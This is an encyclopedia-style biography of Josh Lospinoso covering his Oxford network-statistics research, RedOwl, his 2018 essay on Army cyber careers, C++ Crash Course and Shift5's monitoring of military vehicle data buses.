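# Josh Lospinoso: Army cyber officer, author of C++ Crash Course and co-founder of Shift5

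## West Point, Oxford and RedOwl Analytics, to 2017

Josh Lospinoso is an American statistician, entrepreneur and former Army officer who wrote software for the military's hackers, published the textbook *C++ Crash Course* and co-founded the companies RedOwl Analytics and Shift5. Shift5 monitors the computers inside aircraft, trains and military vehicles. Lospinoso was its chief executive until January 2026 and now sits on its board. He has spent much of his career in or alongside the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and analyses foreign communications, and US Cyber Command, which attacks and defends computer networks. Cyber Command is a military command set up in 2009 and headed by the NSA's director.

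### From the Coast Guard to the Rhodes Scholarship

Lospinoso grew up in New Jersey and was in high school when the attacks of September 11, 2001 led him to consider military service. He first enlisted in the Coast Guard, then moved a year later to the United States Military Academy at West Point, according to *Soldier, Rhodes Scholar, Operations Researcher* (2009), a profile that INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, published the summer he graduated. He majored in economics and operations research, which he had heard of as a teenager. Operations research uses mathematics to make decisions, such as how to route supplies or which of several systems to buy.

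As a cadet, Lospinoso did a placement at the NSA. The agency collected far more data than its analysts could read, a problem that occupied him for the next several years. He thought part of the answer lay in network science, which studies the pattern of connections among people, cells or computers instead of examining each one separately. West Point had a research centre for the subject, and he applied its methods at the agency. He told INFORMS that he had helped pave the way for the NSA to use the approach on intelligence problems. This is his own estimate of his influence on a very large and secretive organisation, though the Rhodes Trust (2008) also credited him with signals intelligence work at top-secret level and many publications on networks.

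His final-year project addressed the same glut of data by helping the Army choose software to handle it. West Point puts its seniors into teams of four for two semesters and gives each team a real client. Lospinoso's team worked for the Army Intelligence Center at Fort Huachuca, Arizona, which needed software to combine communications, financial records and travel documents into one picture for a commander. Private contractors were selling several such packages, and the Army had trouble telling which was best. The team drew up criteria, tested the packages against the center's constraints and recommended one. Timothy Elkins, the professor who advised Lospinoso, remembered the project as "nice work for the fort".

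In November 2008 Lospinoso won a Rhodes Scholarship to study at Oxford. He was one of 32 Americans chosen that year and, by West Point's count, the academy's 88th winner since 1923. He had to write a 1,000-word essay, which he called the hardest he had ever written, and answer a panel's questions for an hour and a half.

His plans changed between the award and his departure. West Point announced that he would take a master's degree in applied statistics and then serve as an infantry officer. By the following August, INFORMS reported that he planned to pursue a doctorate, also had a grant from the National Science Foundation, and expected to return to military intelligence and perhaps to the NSA. He completed the doctorate in 2012.

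### A model of how social ties change

At Oxford Lospinoso worked under Tom Snijders, a statistician who held chairs there and at Groningen in the Netherlands. Snijders had introduced the stochastic actor-oriented model in 2001 to analyse social networks observed only at intervals. For example, a researcher asks every pupil in a school year to name their friends, then asks again some months later. The answers show which friendships have appeared or ended, but not when or in what order. Ordinary statistical methods also assume that observations are independent of one another, and friendships aren't. Whether Anna names Ben depends on whether Ben named Anna, and on who their other friends are.

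The model represents the change between two surveys as a long series of small changes. In *Statistical Models for Dynamics of Social Networks*, Snijders (2011) wrote that the model assumes actors control their own outgoing ties, with some randomness because social behaviour is unpredictable. Lospinoso and Satchell explained how the model works in *Smoking Behavior and Friendship Formation*.

1. The network is a grid of ones and zeros. The entry for Anna and Ben is 1 if Anna names Ben as a friend and 0 if she does not. The entry for Ben and Anna is separate, since friendship need not run both ways.
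2. At random moments one actor gets a chance to change one outgoing tie. In the simplest version every actor gets such chances at the same average rate.
3. That actor scores each option: adding a tie to someone, dropping an existing one, or leaving everything alone. The score is a weighted sum of features of the network that would result, as seen from the actor's position. Typical features are the number of ties the actor sends, how many of them are returned, and how many join friends of friends.
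4. The actor picks an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. In symbols, the probability of option j is exp(f_j) divided by the sum of exp(f_k) over all the options k, where f is the score.

The process then repeats from the new network, and its next step depends only on how the network stands now, whatever its earlier history.

Suppose Anna has no ties yet and gets a chance to change one. Ben has already named her as a friend, but Carla has not. Each tie Anna sends has a weight of −1, since friendships take effort, and a returned tie adds 2. The scores and probabilities are as follows.

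| Anna's option | Score | Exponential of score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name Ben, returning his tie | 1 | 2.72 | 67% |
| Change nothing | 0 | 1.00 | 24% |
| Name Carla, who has not named her | −1 | 0.37 | 9% |

Anna will probably return Ben's friendship, but about one time in eleven she will reach out to Carla instead. Only the differences between scores matter, so if all three scores rose by 5, the percentages would stay the same.

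Researchers usually estimate the weights from the surveys by guessing a set of weights, simulating many networks forward from the first survey, comparing their average features with the second survey, and adjusting the weights until the two agree. They can then use the fitted weights to test, for example, whether pupils prefer friends whose smoking habits match their own, after accounting for the pull of mutual friends.

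Lospinoso and Snijders (2019), in *Goodness of fit for stochastic actor-oriented models*, call the picture of people weighing up options an "as if" assumption, meaning that the formula would follow if people behaved this way, but other behaviour could produce the same formula. The model also has a serious competitor, the temporal exponential random graph model, which describes the network as a whole at each survey and assumes little about who decides what. Leifeld and Cranmer (2015), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of the Temporal Exponential Random Graph Model*, compared the two on simulated data and found that each predicted better the more closely the data matched its own assumptions. Researchers often cannot know in advance which assumptions hold, so methods for checking a fitted model are important. Lospinoso's research at Oxford was largely about these methods.

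### Two ways for the model to go wrong

The first weakness he worked on was the practice of giving each feature one weight for the whole study. People who have just met may choose friends differently from people who have known each other for months, and a single weight averages over the difference. Lospinoso, Schweinberger and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing and accounting for time heterogeneity in stochastic actor oriented models*, introduced a quick test for such differences. Each feature's weight in a given period is a base weight plus a correction for that period, and the test's hypothesis is that all the corrections are zero. Fitting every possible correction would take a great deal of computing, so the test fits only the model without corrections and then checks, period by period, whether its simulations differ from the data in a way that a correction would fix. This takes almost no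 extra computing and also gives a rough estimate of the size of each correction. The US Army paid for part of the research.

Lospinoso and Danielle Satchell tried the method on a small Dutch dataset from repeated surveys of 32 first-year university students about their friendships. Smokers in the group had to walk to a separate area during coffee breaks. With constant weights, smoking seemed to have no clear effect on who befriended whom. When the weights could vary, a non-smoker's estimated probability of choosing a smoker over another non-smoker fell from 0.63 in the first period to 0.50 in the second and 0.38 in the last. Smokers and non-smokers alike were drawn to smokers at first, but later students tended to prefer those who shared their smoking status.

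It neatly shows what averaging can hide, but it is weak evidence about smoking. Lospinoso and Satchell write that the uncertainty around the smoking weights shrank when they let the weights vary, but their estimates show it growing slightly. The largest smoking weight in the final model, 1.94, has a standard error of 1.16. They do say that results from such a small dataset may not generalise.

The other problem was how to tell whether a fitted model resembles the network. Fitting forces the simulations to match the network on the features in the model, such as the number of returned ties, so agreement on those features isn't evidence of a good fit. Lospinoso developed a test in a conference paper and in his doctoral thesis, *Statistical models for social network dynamics* (2012). He and Snijders formally published it in 2019, when he was at Shift5.

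Their test looks at features the model did not use. One is how many people receive one tie, two ties, three ties and so on. Another is the number of steps between any two people, and a third is a count of the 16 possible patterns of ties among three people. The researcher simulates perhaps 1,000 networks from the fitted model and computes these features for each, which gives a cloud of points. The question is how far outside the cloud the real network lies. Simple distance would mislead, because some features vary more than others and many move together, so the test uses the Mahalanobis distance, which corrects for both:

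D = (a − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (a − m)

Here a is the list of features in the real network, m is their average over the simulations and S is the matrix that describes how they vary together. The p-value is the share of simulated networks that lie farther from the average than the real one. A very low p-value indicates a bad fit. If it is zero, the real network is farther from the average than every simulated one, and may be much farther.

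Lospinoso and Snijders added a shortcut for improving a model that fits badly. It predicts, without refitting, how much each candidate feature would reduce the distance, and in their simulations the predicted and actual improvements had a correlation of 0.94. They tested the full procedure by generating networks in which one feature mattered, leaving that feature out of the model and checking whether the procedure identified it. It did so 76% of the time when the missing feature was a preference for popular people and 51% of the time when it was a tendency to befriend friends of friends, but only 1% of the time when it was a preference for people who shared some personal trait. In that last case, the procedure detected no problem at all 92% of the time. The three effects were equally strong by design, but the checks looked only at the shape of the network, where a preference for similar people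 left too little trace. Lospinoso and Snijders concluded that researchers should use several checks, including some aimed at personal traits, and should not let the procedure replace theory.

Both tests are part of RSiena, the free software package that most researchers use to fit these models. More than a decade after the thesis, Snijders was still teaching its goodness-of-fit test in *Model specification* (2023).

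### RedOwl Analytics

In 2009 Lospinoso told INFORMS that he hoped to use network models to find suspicious behaviour in intelligence data. RedOwl Analytics, the Baltimore company he co-founded while at Oxford, looked for suspicious behaviour among a company's own staff. The industry calls this the insider threat, the risk that someone with legitimate access to an organisation's systems harms it through malice or carelessness. Published accounts of RedOwl's product do not show that it used the Oxford models.

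The company's public face was its chief executive, Guy Filippelli. Like Lospinoso, he had graduated from West Point and gone on to Oxford, where he was a Marshall Scholar. He had led software teams as an Army intelligence officer and co-founded a data company, Berico Technologies. Hackett (2015), in *cybersecurity startup RedOwl raises $17 million series b*, dates RedOwl's founding to 2011, and Forcepoint (2017), the security firm that later bought RedOwl, also says it was operating from that year. Other accounts give 2012, but the earlier date has better support. Lospinoso was at Oxford in both years.

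RedOwl's software combined records that companies usually keep separate, such as network activity, email, physical movements and financial data, and searched them for anomalies. Heath Thompson, the Forcepoint executive who took over the business, told Washington Technology (*Forcepoint adds RedOwl to people-focused cyber portfolio*) that such analysis compares a person with others in similar jobs, departments or locations. A payroll clerk who downloaded engineering drawings would stand out, for example, but an engineer would not. Besides issuing alerts, the software let investigators explore the surrounding records. Jay Leek, the security chief at the investment firm Blackstone, said that investigations that once took days now took five minutes or less. Leek had compared 15 products before choosing RedOwl, but by the time he said this, Blackstone was an investor and he was on RedOwl's board.

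Demand rose sharply after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked agency documents in 2013. Filippelli told Hackett that the product had gone from an optional extra to something customers needed.

The privacy objection is that an employer has to collect every employee's email and movements to find the one who is stealing files, and the software then treats a departure from the norm as a clue to intent. Filippelli's description of the product does little to narrow this concern. He told eWEEK, in *Forcepoint Acquires Security Analytics Vendor RedOwl*, that it had also turned up legal and financial risks that were not security breaches, and that there was great value in catching people who were merely negligent. Forcepoint came closest to answering the objection at the time of the sale, when it said that fuller context helps an employer distinguish carelessness and stolen credentials from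 malice, and that a company that watches behaviour can leave its staff free to use confidential data. The first point would benefit a worker wrongly suspected, but the argument is mostly about what the employer gains. Neither Forcepoint in its announcement nor Filippelli in his interviews with Hackett and eWEEK discussed consent or what employees would be told.

Reports of RedOwl's funding conflict. Hackett reported a $17 million round in July 2015 that brought the total to nearly $30 million, but eWEEK put the venture capital raised by August 2017 at $21.6 million. The larger figure may include funding other than venture capital. The company was small, with 35 staff in mid-2015.

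Forcepoint announced its purchase of RedOwl on 28 August 2017 and did not disclose the price. Some biographies of Lospinoso name Raytheon, the defence contractor, as the buyer, and The Org's *Josh Lospinoso* has "Raytheon/Forcepoint". The confusion arose because Raytheon was Forcepoint's majority owner at the time. Raytheon had bought the security firm Websense for $1.9 billion in 2015, and the business took the name Forcepoint in January 2016.

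Lospinoso's own role at RedOwl is much harder to establish. The Org calls him a co-founder, but Forcepoint's *Guy Filippelli* and Hackett's article both describe Filippelli as "founder and CEO". Neither Hackett's article nor the coverage of the sale mentions Lospinoso. The record does not show whether he wrote any of the software, how much of the company he owned or when he stopped working on it. He was an Army officer throughout, and by the time RedOwl was raising its largest sums he was building hacking tools for the military.

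## Army cyber service, the 2018 essay and C++ Crash Course, 2014 to 2019

The best contemporary record of Lospinoso's Army career is the short biography under *Fish Out of Water* (2018), an essay he wrote for the defence magazine War on the Rocks as he prepared to leave. He completed the basic course for infantry officers and Ranger School, a gruelling small-unit leadership course, and transferred to the Army's new Cyber Branch in 2014. There he became one of the Army's first journeyman (past apprentice level) tool developers. By July 2018 he was a captain and technical director of the tool development organisation in the Cyber National Mission Force, the Cyber Command unit that tracks and counters foreign adversaries in cyberspace. He was resigning from active duty to finish a programming book and prepare another company.

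Tool developers write the software that military cyber operators use. The operators gain and keep control of a computer system to collect information from an adversary, change how the system behaves, or hunt for intruders on a friendly network. A developer may have to write anything from a web application to firmware, the software built into a device. Lospinoso wrote that Cyber Command had planned to fill both jobs almost entirely with junior enlisted people and civilians, but turned to junior officers when it struggled to recruit and keep enough of them.

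By these dates, he was an Army officer for about nine years, including about four as a cyber officer. Other sources give longer periods. Shift5's *Our Leadership Team* credits him with 10 years as a cyber officer, and DefenseScoop credits him with more than a dozen as "a captain and cyber officer". Frank Bajak of the Associated Press wrote in *Insider Q&A* that Lospinoso had spent over a decade writing hacking tools for the NSA and Cyber Command. His author biography on Goodreads lists 15 years in the Army.

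None of these accounts mentions time in the reserves, but earlier service could explain the longer totals. A 2009 graduate would have entered West Point in 2005, and cadets belong to the Army, so about 13 years passed between his arrival and his resignation. Adding his year in the Coast Guard and counting to the book's publication in 2019 gives roughly 15, although the Coast Guard is a separate service. Earlier service can't account for ten years as a cyber officer by 2018, because the branch was then four years old and he was a doctoral student until 2012.

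### The argument of "Fish Out of Water"

Lospinoso argued that the military drove out its most skilled programmers by promoting people for time served and administrative work. He began with a remark by General Paul Nakasone, who then led both Cyber Command and the NSA, that the best coders were 50 to 100 times better than their peers. The law on officers' careers made little allowance for such differences. Only about 3% of officers were promoted early, and the boards that chose them consisted of senior officers, few of whom had technical backgrounds. Such a board might not recognise an exceptional programmer even if the law let it promote one early.

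Cyber Command's two chains of command made this worse. Every member had an operational commander, who directed missions, and an administrative commander, who tracked fitness tests, drug screening and mandatory training. The administrative side wrote the evaluations that promotions depended on, and it tended to reserve its best marks for officers in its own command jobs. A hacker who wanted to be promoted therefore had to spend a year or two away from missions in a job that, by Lospinoso's account, required almost no technical skill beyond PowerPoint.

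The arrangement came from the Army's signal and intelligence branches, where it made sense. When an intelligence unit lends people to an infantry battalion, for instance, someone has to look after them while someone else directs their work. Lospinoso thought it only caused confusion in Cyber Command, and he wanted each person to have one boss. He rejected the easier fix of putting hackers into the administrative jobs. He argued that colonels and lieutenant colonels set the culture, so a junior commander could change little, and that there were too few skilled people to spare from operations.

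Pay was another grievance. Military physicians and lawyers received substantial bonuses, but a hacker's retention bonus never exceeded a few hundred dollars a month. Tool developers also had to inspect software the government was buying from contractors. This software often closely resembled what a good developer produced every three months, but it cost several times that developer's annual salary.

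Lospinoso argued that praise did not make up for the money, because it came from people who could not judge the work. He cited the Air Force's cyber commander, who had told a Senate hearing that he was a fighter pilot, not a technologist. He wrote that few commanders at lieutenant colonel or above could have done an operator's or developer's job, whereas commanders of fighter squadrons and submarines had excelled at the work of the people under them.

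### How well the argument holds

The weakest part of the 2018 essay is its evidence that good people were leaving in damaging numbers. Lospinoso acknowledged that the services reported satisfactory retention to Congress but replied, without giving a count, that he had personally seen too many exceptional people leave.

Both could be true. Suppose a force has 1,000 people, of whom 20 each do the work of 50 colleagues. If those 20 leave, the force keeps 98% of its people but loses about half its output, so the overall retention rate could stay high even if the people Lospinoso was worried about left. But the example depends on Nakasone's ratio, which was a remark and not a measurement, and on the best people leaving more often than others. Lospinoso's experience supports the second assumption but doesn't show how common the problem was.

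He also opened with a complaint by Ash Carter, a former defense secretary, that Cyber Command had contributed little to the fight against the Islamic State. Carter said the command had never produced effective cyber weapons. He also said that when it did make something useful, intelligence agencies tended to delay or block its use for fear of losing a source of information, a dispute that keeping better programmers would not have settled.

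The essay is more persuasive on incentives, since the effect of the two chains of command follows from who writes the evaluations. Lospinoso also addressed an awkward question raised by his complaint, which was why hackers should be in uniform at all. Contractors had written such software for decades, and he conceded that many operators could be civilians too. He argued that the best senior leaders would need deep technical experience, and that the military should accept talented people in whatever role they wanted to serve. This supports keeping some hackers in uniform, but it doesn't establish how many the military needs.

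### Doctors as a model

Lospinoso's main remedy was to treat hackers as the military treats its physicians. The military pays for a doctor's training and gets years of service in return. It promotes doctors at regular intervals and mostly leaves them to see patients. Most leave when their obligation ends, but some stay and move into hospital administration. Lospinoso proposed choosing promising graduates of the service academies and university officer programmes, paying for two or three years of graduate school, and requiring six years of service afterwards. They would get special pay and could do technical work for their whole career, perhaps reaching colonel, as specialised surgeons do.

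The six-year obligation addressed commanders' reluctance, described earlier in the essay, to send people on advanced courses when they might take their new skills to a private employer. The comparison with medicine is weaker on selection. Physicians qualify through medical school, residency and board certification, but Lospinoso himself wrote that hackers came from no certified university programme and that nobody had found a substitute for learning on the job. A graduate degree would therefore be a much poorer guide to who deserved the special treatment.

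New graduates would take many years to reach senior command, so he proposed three quicker measures:

- **Direct commissions at senior rank.** The services could already make a civilian expert an officer, but only up to first lieutenant. Lospinoso wanted them to be able to hire a leading security researcher to command a battalion of tool developers.
- **Early promotion.** Generals in the cyber branch would pick out the best junior officers and promote them without waiting for a central board.
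- **Reserve service.** Incentives would keep departing hackers in the National Guard or Reserves, from which they might return as leaders.

Lospinoso did not address one difficulty with early promotion. If most senior cyber officers could not judge technical work, their generals might choose no better than the boards, so the Army would do better to bring in experienced outsiders before granting early promotions.

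Lospinoso cited Brigadier General Stephen Hager, then second in command of the Cyber National Mission Force, as his example for the reserves. Hager had left active duty in 1995, joined the Army Reserve and become a software engineer in Silicon Valley. Nearly two decades later he returned to oversee construction of a military communications network in Afghanistan. Lospinoso called Hager a rare exception among commanders, though Hager was a superior in his own organisation.

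The Army already relied heavily on part-time soldiers. Fortune (2017) reported that just over half of the Army's 41 cyber teams came from the National Guard and Reserve. But the Army lacked a full picture of their skills. Nakasone, who then led the Army's cyber command, told Fortune that he wanted to know which reservists had trained as certified ethical hackers, who are qualified to test a system by attacking it with permission. A reservist's file normally covered military assignments and schooling, so it could omit their civilian job.

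### What changed afterwards

Congress loosened the promotion law within weeks of the essay. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2019, which became law in August 2018, let the services appoint people with scarce civilian skills at ranks up to colonel. It also let them give temporary promotions to officers with critical skills and move the most able up the promotion list. The act removed two of the legal obstacles Lospinoso had described, but he did not prompt the change, because both houses had passed their versions of the bill before the essay appeared.

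The services still had to use the new powers. The U.S. Army's *Cyber Snapshot* describes a programme that lets qualified civilians and serving soldiers enter the cyber corps directly as officers. In March 2025 the Virginia National Guard appointed Robert M. Lee, a veteran, as a lieutenant colonel. Keller (2025) reported in *91st Cyber Brigade direct commissions veteran as LTC* that this was the first such appointment in the Army National Guard's cyber field. The appointment comes close to what Lospinoso had wanted nearly seven years earlier, but Lee became executive officer of a Guard support centre, not commander of a full-time battalion of tool developers.

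In November 2025 the Pentagon announced a new system for staffing Cyber Command. It gives the command a larger part in recruiting, training and assigning its people, and is meant to offer more specialised careers. This should narrow the gap between those who direct the work and those who manage the careers. The Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines still supply and promote the personnel, so each hacker will still have more than one boss.

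Supporters of a separate cyber service want to end that division by creating one organisation that recruits and promotes by its own standards. In the defence act for fiscal 2025, Congress ordered an outside study of the idea. Lospinoso had left the question open in 2018 and urged cheaper reforms in the meantime. If his argument is right, a new service would start with many of the non-technical leaders he complained about, because its first colonels and generals would have to come largely from the existing services. It could correct this only over time, by promoting different people.

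### The book

No Starch Press published *C++ Crash Course*, the book Lospinoso left active duty to finish, in September 2019. C++ is a programming language for software that has to be fast and compact or that works closely with hardware. According to his Goodreads biography, Lospinoso had built and taught the course that Cyber Command uses to teach the language to its junior developers. In the book's acknowledgments, he thanks Kyle Willmon and Aaron Bray for teaching him C++, and an uncle who gave him a well-worn programming manual when he was ten. He also admits that writing half of what he had proposed took twice as long as planned.

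C++ Crash Course is a 792-page book for people who can already program. It opens with a preface for experienced C programmers, since C++ developed from C. Part I covers the core language in nine chapters. Its programs only print text to the screen, because Lospinoso wanted readers to form a mental model of the language before they built anything impressive. Part II has twelve chapters on ready-made libraries for jobs such as handling files, running tasks in parallel and communicating over networks. In the chapter on testing, readers develop the software for an autonomous vehicle's brakes, writing a test for each requirement before the code that meets it.

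O'Reilly's contents list for *C++ Crash Course* puts *The Object Life Cycle* in chapter 4, before basic material such as loops and functions. An object in C++ is a region of memory that holds data, and the chapter follows it from when the program sets that memory aside until it gives the memory back. The subject comes early because C++ programmers must manage resources that many other languages manage for them. A program leaks a resource if it opens a file or takes memory and never releases it. Microsoft's *Object lifetime and resource management (RAII)* explains that a leaked resource stays unavailable to other programs until the leaking one ends. Leaks are therefore especially troublesome in software that has to run for months.

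The C++ solution is to make an object the owner of the resource. The object acquires the resource when the program creates it, and releases the resource when the program destroys it. Here is a small example with a file:

```cpp
#include <cstdio>

struct LogFile {
    std::FILE* handle;
    LogFile(const char* name) : handle{ std::fopen(name, "a") } {}
    ~LogFile() { if (handle) std::fclose(handle); }
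};

void record_speed(int speed) {
    LogFile file{ "speeds.txt" };
    if (!file.handle || speed < 0) return;
    std::fprintf(file.handle, "%d\n", speed);
}
```

The line that begins with `~LogFile` is the destructor, the code that runs when a `LogFile` object is destroyed. The object called `file` exists only during one call to `record_speed`. C++ destroys the object and closes the file when the function reaches its last line, and also when a negative speed makes the function stop early without writing anything. In C, the programmer would have to write the closing instruction before every exit, and forgetting one would leave the file open.

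If the program copied `file`, both copies would own the same open file and try to close it. The chapter therefore next covers copying and moving objects, where the programmer decides whether a copy gets its own resource, takes over the original's or is forbidden.

### Reviews and errors

Ian Bruntlett (2020) reviewed the book for ACCU, an association of programmers, and highly recommended it after five months of reading. He found the order of topics unusual but good, and the many worked examples helped him learn. He criticized it for printing text with `printf`, a function from C, instead of C++'s own facilities, and for overlooking the keyword `protected`, which restricts access to parts of an object. He also thought its advice to let the compiler work out the type of every variable was extreme. More seriously for a book about C++17, the 2017 version of the language, it gave the 2011 rules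 for the order in which a program evaluates an expression.

The first printings also contained many mistakes, which the companion site, *About C++ Crash Course*, lists page by page. Many are misprints, but others affect how the programs run. The book used the wrong code for printing sizes throughout. A routine for breaking a number into its prime factors kept each factor only once, so it would have given 2 and 3 for 12 instead of 2, 2 and 3. In an example of the book's central lesson, an object that owns memory could be created without a valid address, and its destructor might then try to release memory it had never acquired. The fourth printing corrected the size code and dozens of other errors, but the site's list of changes for that printing doesn't include the factor routine or the ownership example.

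Readers have mostly rated C++ Crash Course well, with 89 of its 106 Goodreads ratings at four or five stars and none at one. One of the warmest written reviews is by an editor of the book, who disclosed the connection. Several programmers returning to C++ after a decade or more found it a good way to catch up. Other readers wanted more explanation. One called the book confusing and said that its fast pace meant missing information, and another was surprised to find no introduction to header files, which let separate parts of a program share declarations. A third thought the last chapters relied too heavily on Boost, a collection of libraries outside the official standard. The book is long because it covers many subjects, several of them briefly.

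Lospinoso published all the example programs from *C++ Crash Course* as open-source code on GitHub, where readers can also report errors. His 2018 biography mentions a blog. Counts of his academic work vary. Goodreads gives over twenty peer-reviewed articles, while Shift5's biography gives "dozens".

### The second edition

A second edition for C++20, the 2020 version of the language, has been on booksellers' lists for years. No Starch Press has released some chapters through "Early Access", before the book is finished. The planned contents add chapters on coroutines, which are functions that can pause and resume, and on modules, a newer way to divide a program into parts. A chapter on ranges replaces the one on iterators, the older tool for stepping through a collection. According to the Australian bookseller QBD's listing, the new edition also replaces `printf` with a modern C++ equivalent,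 which would address one of Bruntlett's objections.

The finished book has probably not appeared. Boffins, another Australian shop, dated it September 2021. The Portobello Bookshop in Scotland gave 4 March 2025 and warned of a supplier delay, and the German retailer lesen.de then expected it on 19 August 2025. QBD gives no publication date and marks the book out of print, while another seller lists it for 2 January 2079, evidently a placeholder. The only sign of publication is that the British distributor Turnaround lists the book as in stock, but it warns on the same page that its stock information may be wrong. Several listings give the length as 792 pages, the same as the first edition, even though the new contents have two more chapters. The sellers seem to have copied the old figure, which they would have had no reason to do if they had a printed copy.

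## Founding Shift5 and monitoring the computers inside vehicles, 2018 to 2023

Lospinoso was preparing to start Shift5 when he left active duty. The company grew out of tests he had run on military equipment. According to *From Fivers*, a Shift5 account of its origins, he saw that hundreds of simple computers run a weapon system, which is a weapon and the vehicle, sensors and electronics that make it work. These computers control everything from steering to navigation and exchange messages over networks with few of the usual defences. The security industry had spent decades protecting office computers but had done much less for operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment.

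Congress had already ordered the Pentagon, in section 1647 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2016, to evaluate the cyber vulnerabilities of its major weapon systems by the end of 2019 and to plan how to reduce the risks. Defense One's *Congress Orders $200M Antivirus Scan for the Pentagon's Major Weapons* (2015) put the cost at $200 million. Shift5 does not say whether Lospinoso's own tests were part of this programme.

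### What the testers found

In October 2018, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, published *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, its first report on the subject. Auditors reviewed tests of weapons under development between 2012 and 2017. Nearly every major programme tested had weaknesses that an enemy could have used to disrupt its mission. One two-person test team got into a system within an hour and had full control within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds, and a third displayed a message on users' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. Some programme offices had known about weaknesses and left them in place. One office had fixed only one of the 20 weaknesses found in an earlier test.

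Operators were also bad at noticing intruders. One test team worked for several weeks before anyone detected it. Another rebooted a system to imitate an attack, and the operators suspected nothing because the system often crashed. On a third system, detection software correctly identified the intruders, but its warning was always red, so people had stopped paying attention to it.

These tests took place before the weapons entered service, and the manufacturers may have fixed some of the faults before then. Some programme officials also objected that testers had received more information than an enemy would have. The testers replied that an enemy could spend months or years on an attack, while they usually had days or weeks. It matters more for Shift5 that the tests generally left out industrial control systems and devices with no internet connection, which are the closest equivalents in GAO's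 report to the computers the company wanted to protect. GAO had strong evidence that weapons were easy to break into, but much less evidence about what an intruder could do to the computers deep inside them.

The problem persisted after the 2019 deadline. In June 2025 GAO wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that weak cybersecurity practices still left the military vulnerable, MeriTalk reported. By then Hegseth had ordered deep cuts to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose findings GAO had cited in 2018. He projected in a memo that the cuts would save $300 million a year. GAO examined them in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The office's authorised civilian positions fell from 126 to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, and by February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 fast-track weapons projects.

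GAO's latest annual review, *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), covers 104 of the most expensive programmes and reports how many complete key cybersecurity assessments before major milestones. A fall in reported weaknesses could mean only that fewer people were looking for them, because so few independent testers are left.

### Three founders and two founding dates

Washington Technology's *Shift5 hires former L3Harris exec as interim CEO* (2026) dates the company to 2018, while *Operational Intelligence for the Modern Age*, on the company's website, gives 2019. Neither gives a date of incorporation. The nearest official date is 1 January 2019, when the company's retirement plan took effect, according to the Department of Labor's *Form 5500 Annual Return/Report of Employee Benefit Plan* (2025). Employers can sometimes backdate a plan to the start of the year, so this fits either account.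 Nasdaq Private Market's *Shift5 Stock* lists the first sale of shares on 25 June 2019. Lospinoso was already preparing a company in July 2018, so the founders probably began work that year and formally set up the business by mid-2019.

The company also says that GAO's 2018 report compelled Lospinoso to leave the military, but he had announced his resignation three months before GAO published it. The report may still have helped him persuade customers and investors.

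In its first funding announcement, Shift5 (2019) described its founders as three former Army officers who had developed cyber capabilities for the military and intelligence agencies. Later company accounts often mention only Lospinoso and Michael Weigand. The third founder was James Correnti. SalesTechStar's *Shift5 Further Expands Executive Team to Accelerate Growth* lists him as part of the founding team and as chief architect. Little else about his contribution is public.

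Weigand's background was closer to the product than Lospinoso's. He had a computer science degree from West Point and had spent eight years in the Army, first in the infantry and then as one of its first cyber operations officers. His company biography credits him with a large part in establishing both the Army's programme for keeping its vehicles and weapons working under cyberattack and its first unit for developing cyber tools.

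In September 2019, Weigand was chief executive and Lospinoso was chief research officer. By June 2021, Lospinoso was chief executive and Weigand was chief growth officer (Shift5, 2021). That month Joe Lea, who had worked at the security firms Tanium and Armis, replaced Weigand as president.

Squadra Ventures led Shift5's first announced investment, a $2.5 million round. Squadra's managing partner, Guy Filippelli, had been chief executive of RedOwl. He already knew Lospinoso's work better than most investors could have, but he was hardly impartial about it.

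### Why the computers trust every message

The computers inside a vehicle exchange messages over a data bus, a set of shared wires. In military aviation the most common design is MIL-STD-1553, which the Pentagon published in 1973 and last revised substantially in 1978. Aircraft from the F-15 to the F-35 use it. Stan, Elovici and colleagues (2017) explain in *Protecting Military Avionics Platforms from Attacks on MIL-STD-1553 Communication Bus* that one computer, the bus controller, tells up to 31 others when to send and receive data, mostly in a fixed order and at fixed times. Every device receives every message, including those meant for others.

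A command on this bus is 20 bits long. Three bits mark its beginning and one checks for transmission errors, which leaves 16 for the content:

- five give the address of the computer that should act;
- one tells it whether to send or receive;
- five select a function or location within that computer;
- five give the number of pieces of data involved.

That uses all 16, leaving no room to identify the sender. A computer that receives a correctly formed command cannot determine whether the bus controller or an intruder sent it. The error check catches accidental damage, but it doesn't stop an attacker, who can calculate the right value as easily as the controller can.

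The designers were worried about breakdowns rather than intruders, so they gave the bus a backup channel and required the computers to acknowledge most messages. They finished the 1978 version several years before researchers first reported denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a computer so that it can't do its job.

### From raw messages to an alert

The same openness makes the bus easy to monitor. The standard allows for a bus monitor, which receives everything sent on the bus and never transmits. A recording device connected this way can collect all the bus's traffic without changing the computers already on it. Shift5's first three products, called Intake, Engine and Gauge Cluster, worked together to collect and analyse this kind of data.

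The recorded data must then be translated, because the standard does not define what each piece of data means. Suppose an altitude sensor sends the 16 bits 0001001110001000, which is the number 5,000 in binary. If the sensor's documentation defines one unit as two feet, the aircraft is at 10,000 feet. Without the documentation, an analyst must work out the meaning by comparing the changing numbers with what the aircraft is doing. A company that monitors many kinds of vehicle must translate the data for each type of equipment, including some with unique message formats.

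Software can then look for trouble in two ways, both of which Shift5 advertised in 2019. Fixed rules catch things that should never happen, such as a command to lower the landing gear at cruising speed. Machine learning uses examples to establish what normal traffic looks like and flags departures from it. The second method is easier on a 1553 bus, which carries messages on a regular timetable, than on an office network, where people open files and send messages at unpredictable times.

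Stan and colleagues built a detector that learned the usual sequence of messages and caught all three kinds of attack they tried on real bus hardware. On recordings from a working system, it needed only two to five seconds of training traffic to reach a very low rate of false alarms. *AnoMili* (Levy, Maman and colleagues, 2022) combined several defences, including one that recognises unauthorised devices even when they only listen. Its detection rates exceeded 99.45%. Both groups tested their own prototypes against attacks they had chosen, so the results show that the approach can work but not how well Shift5's product performs.

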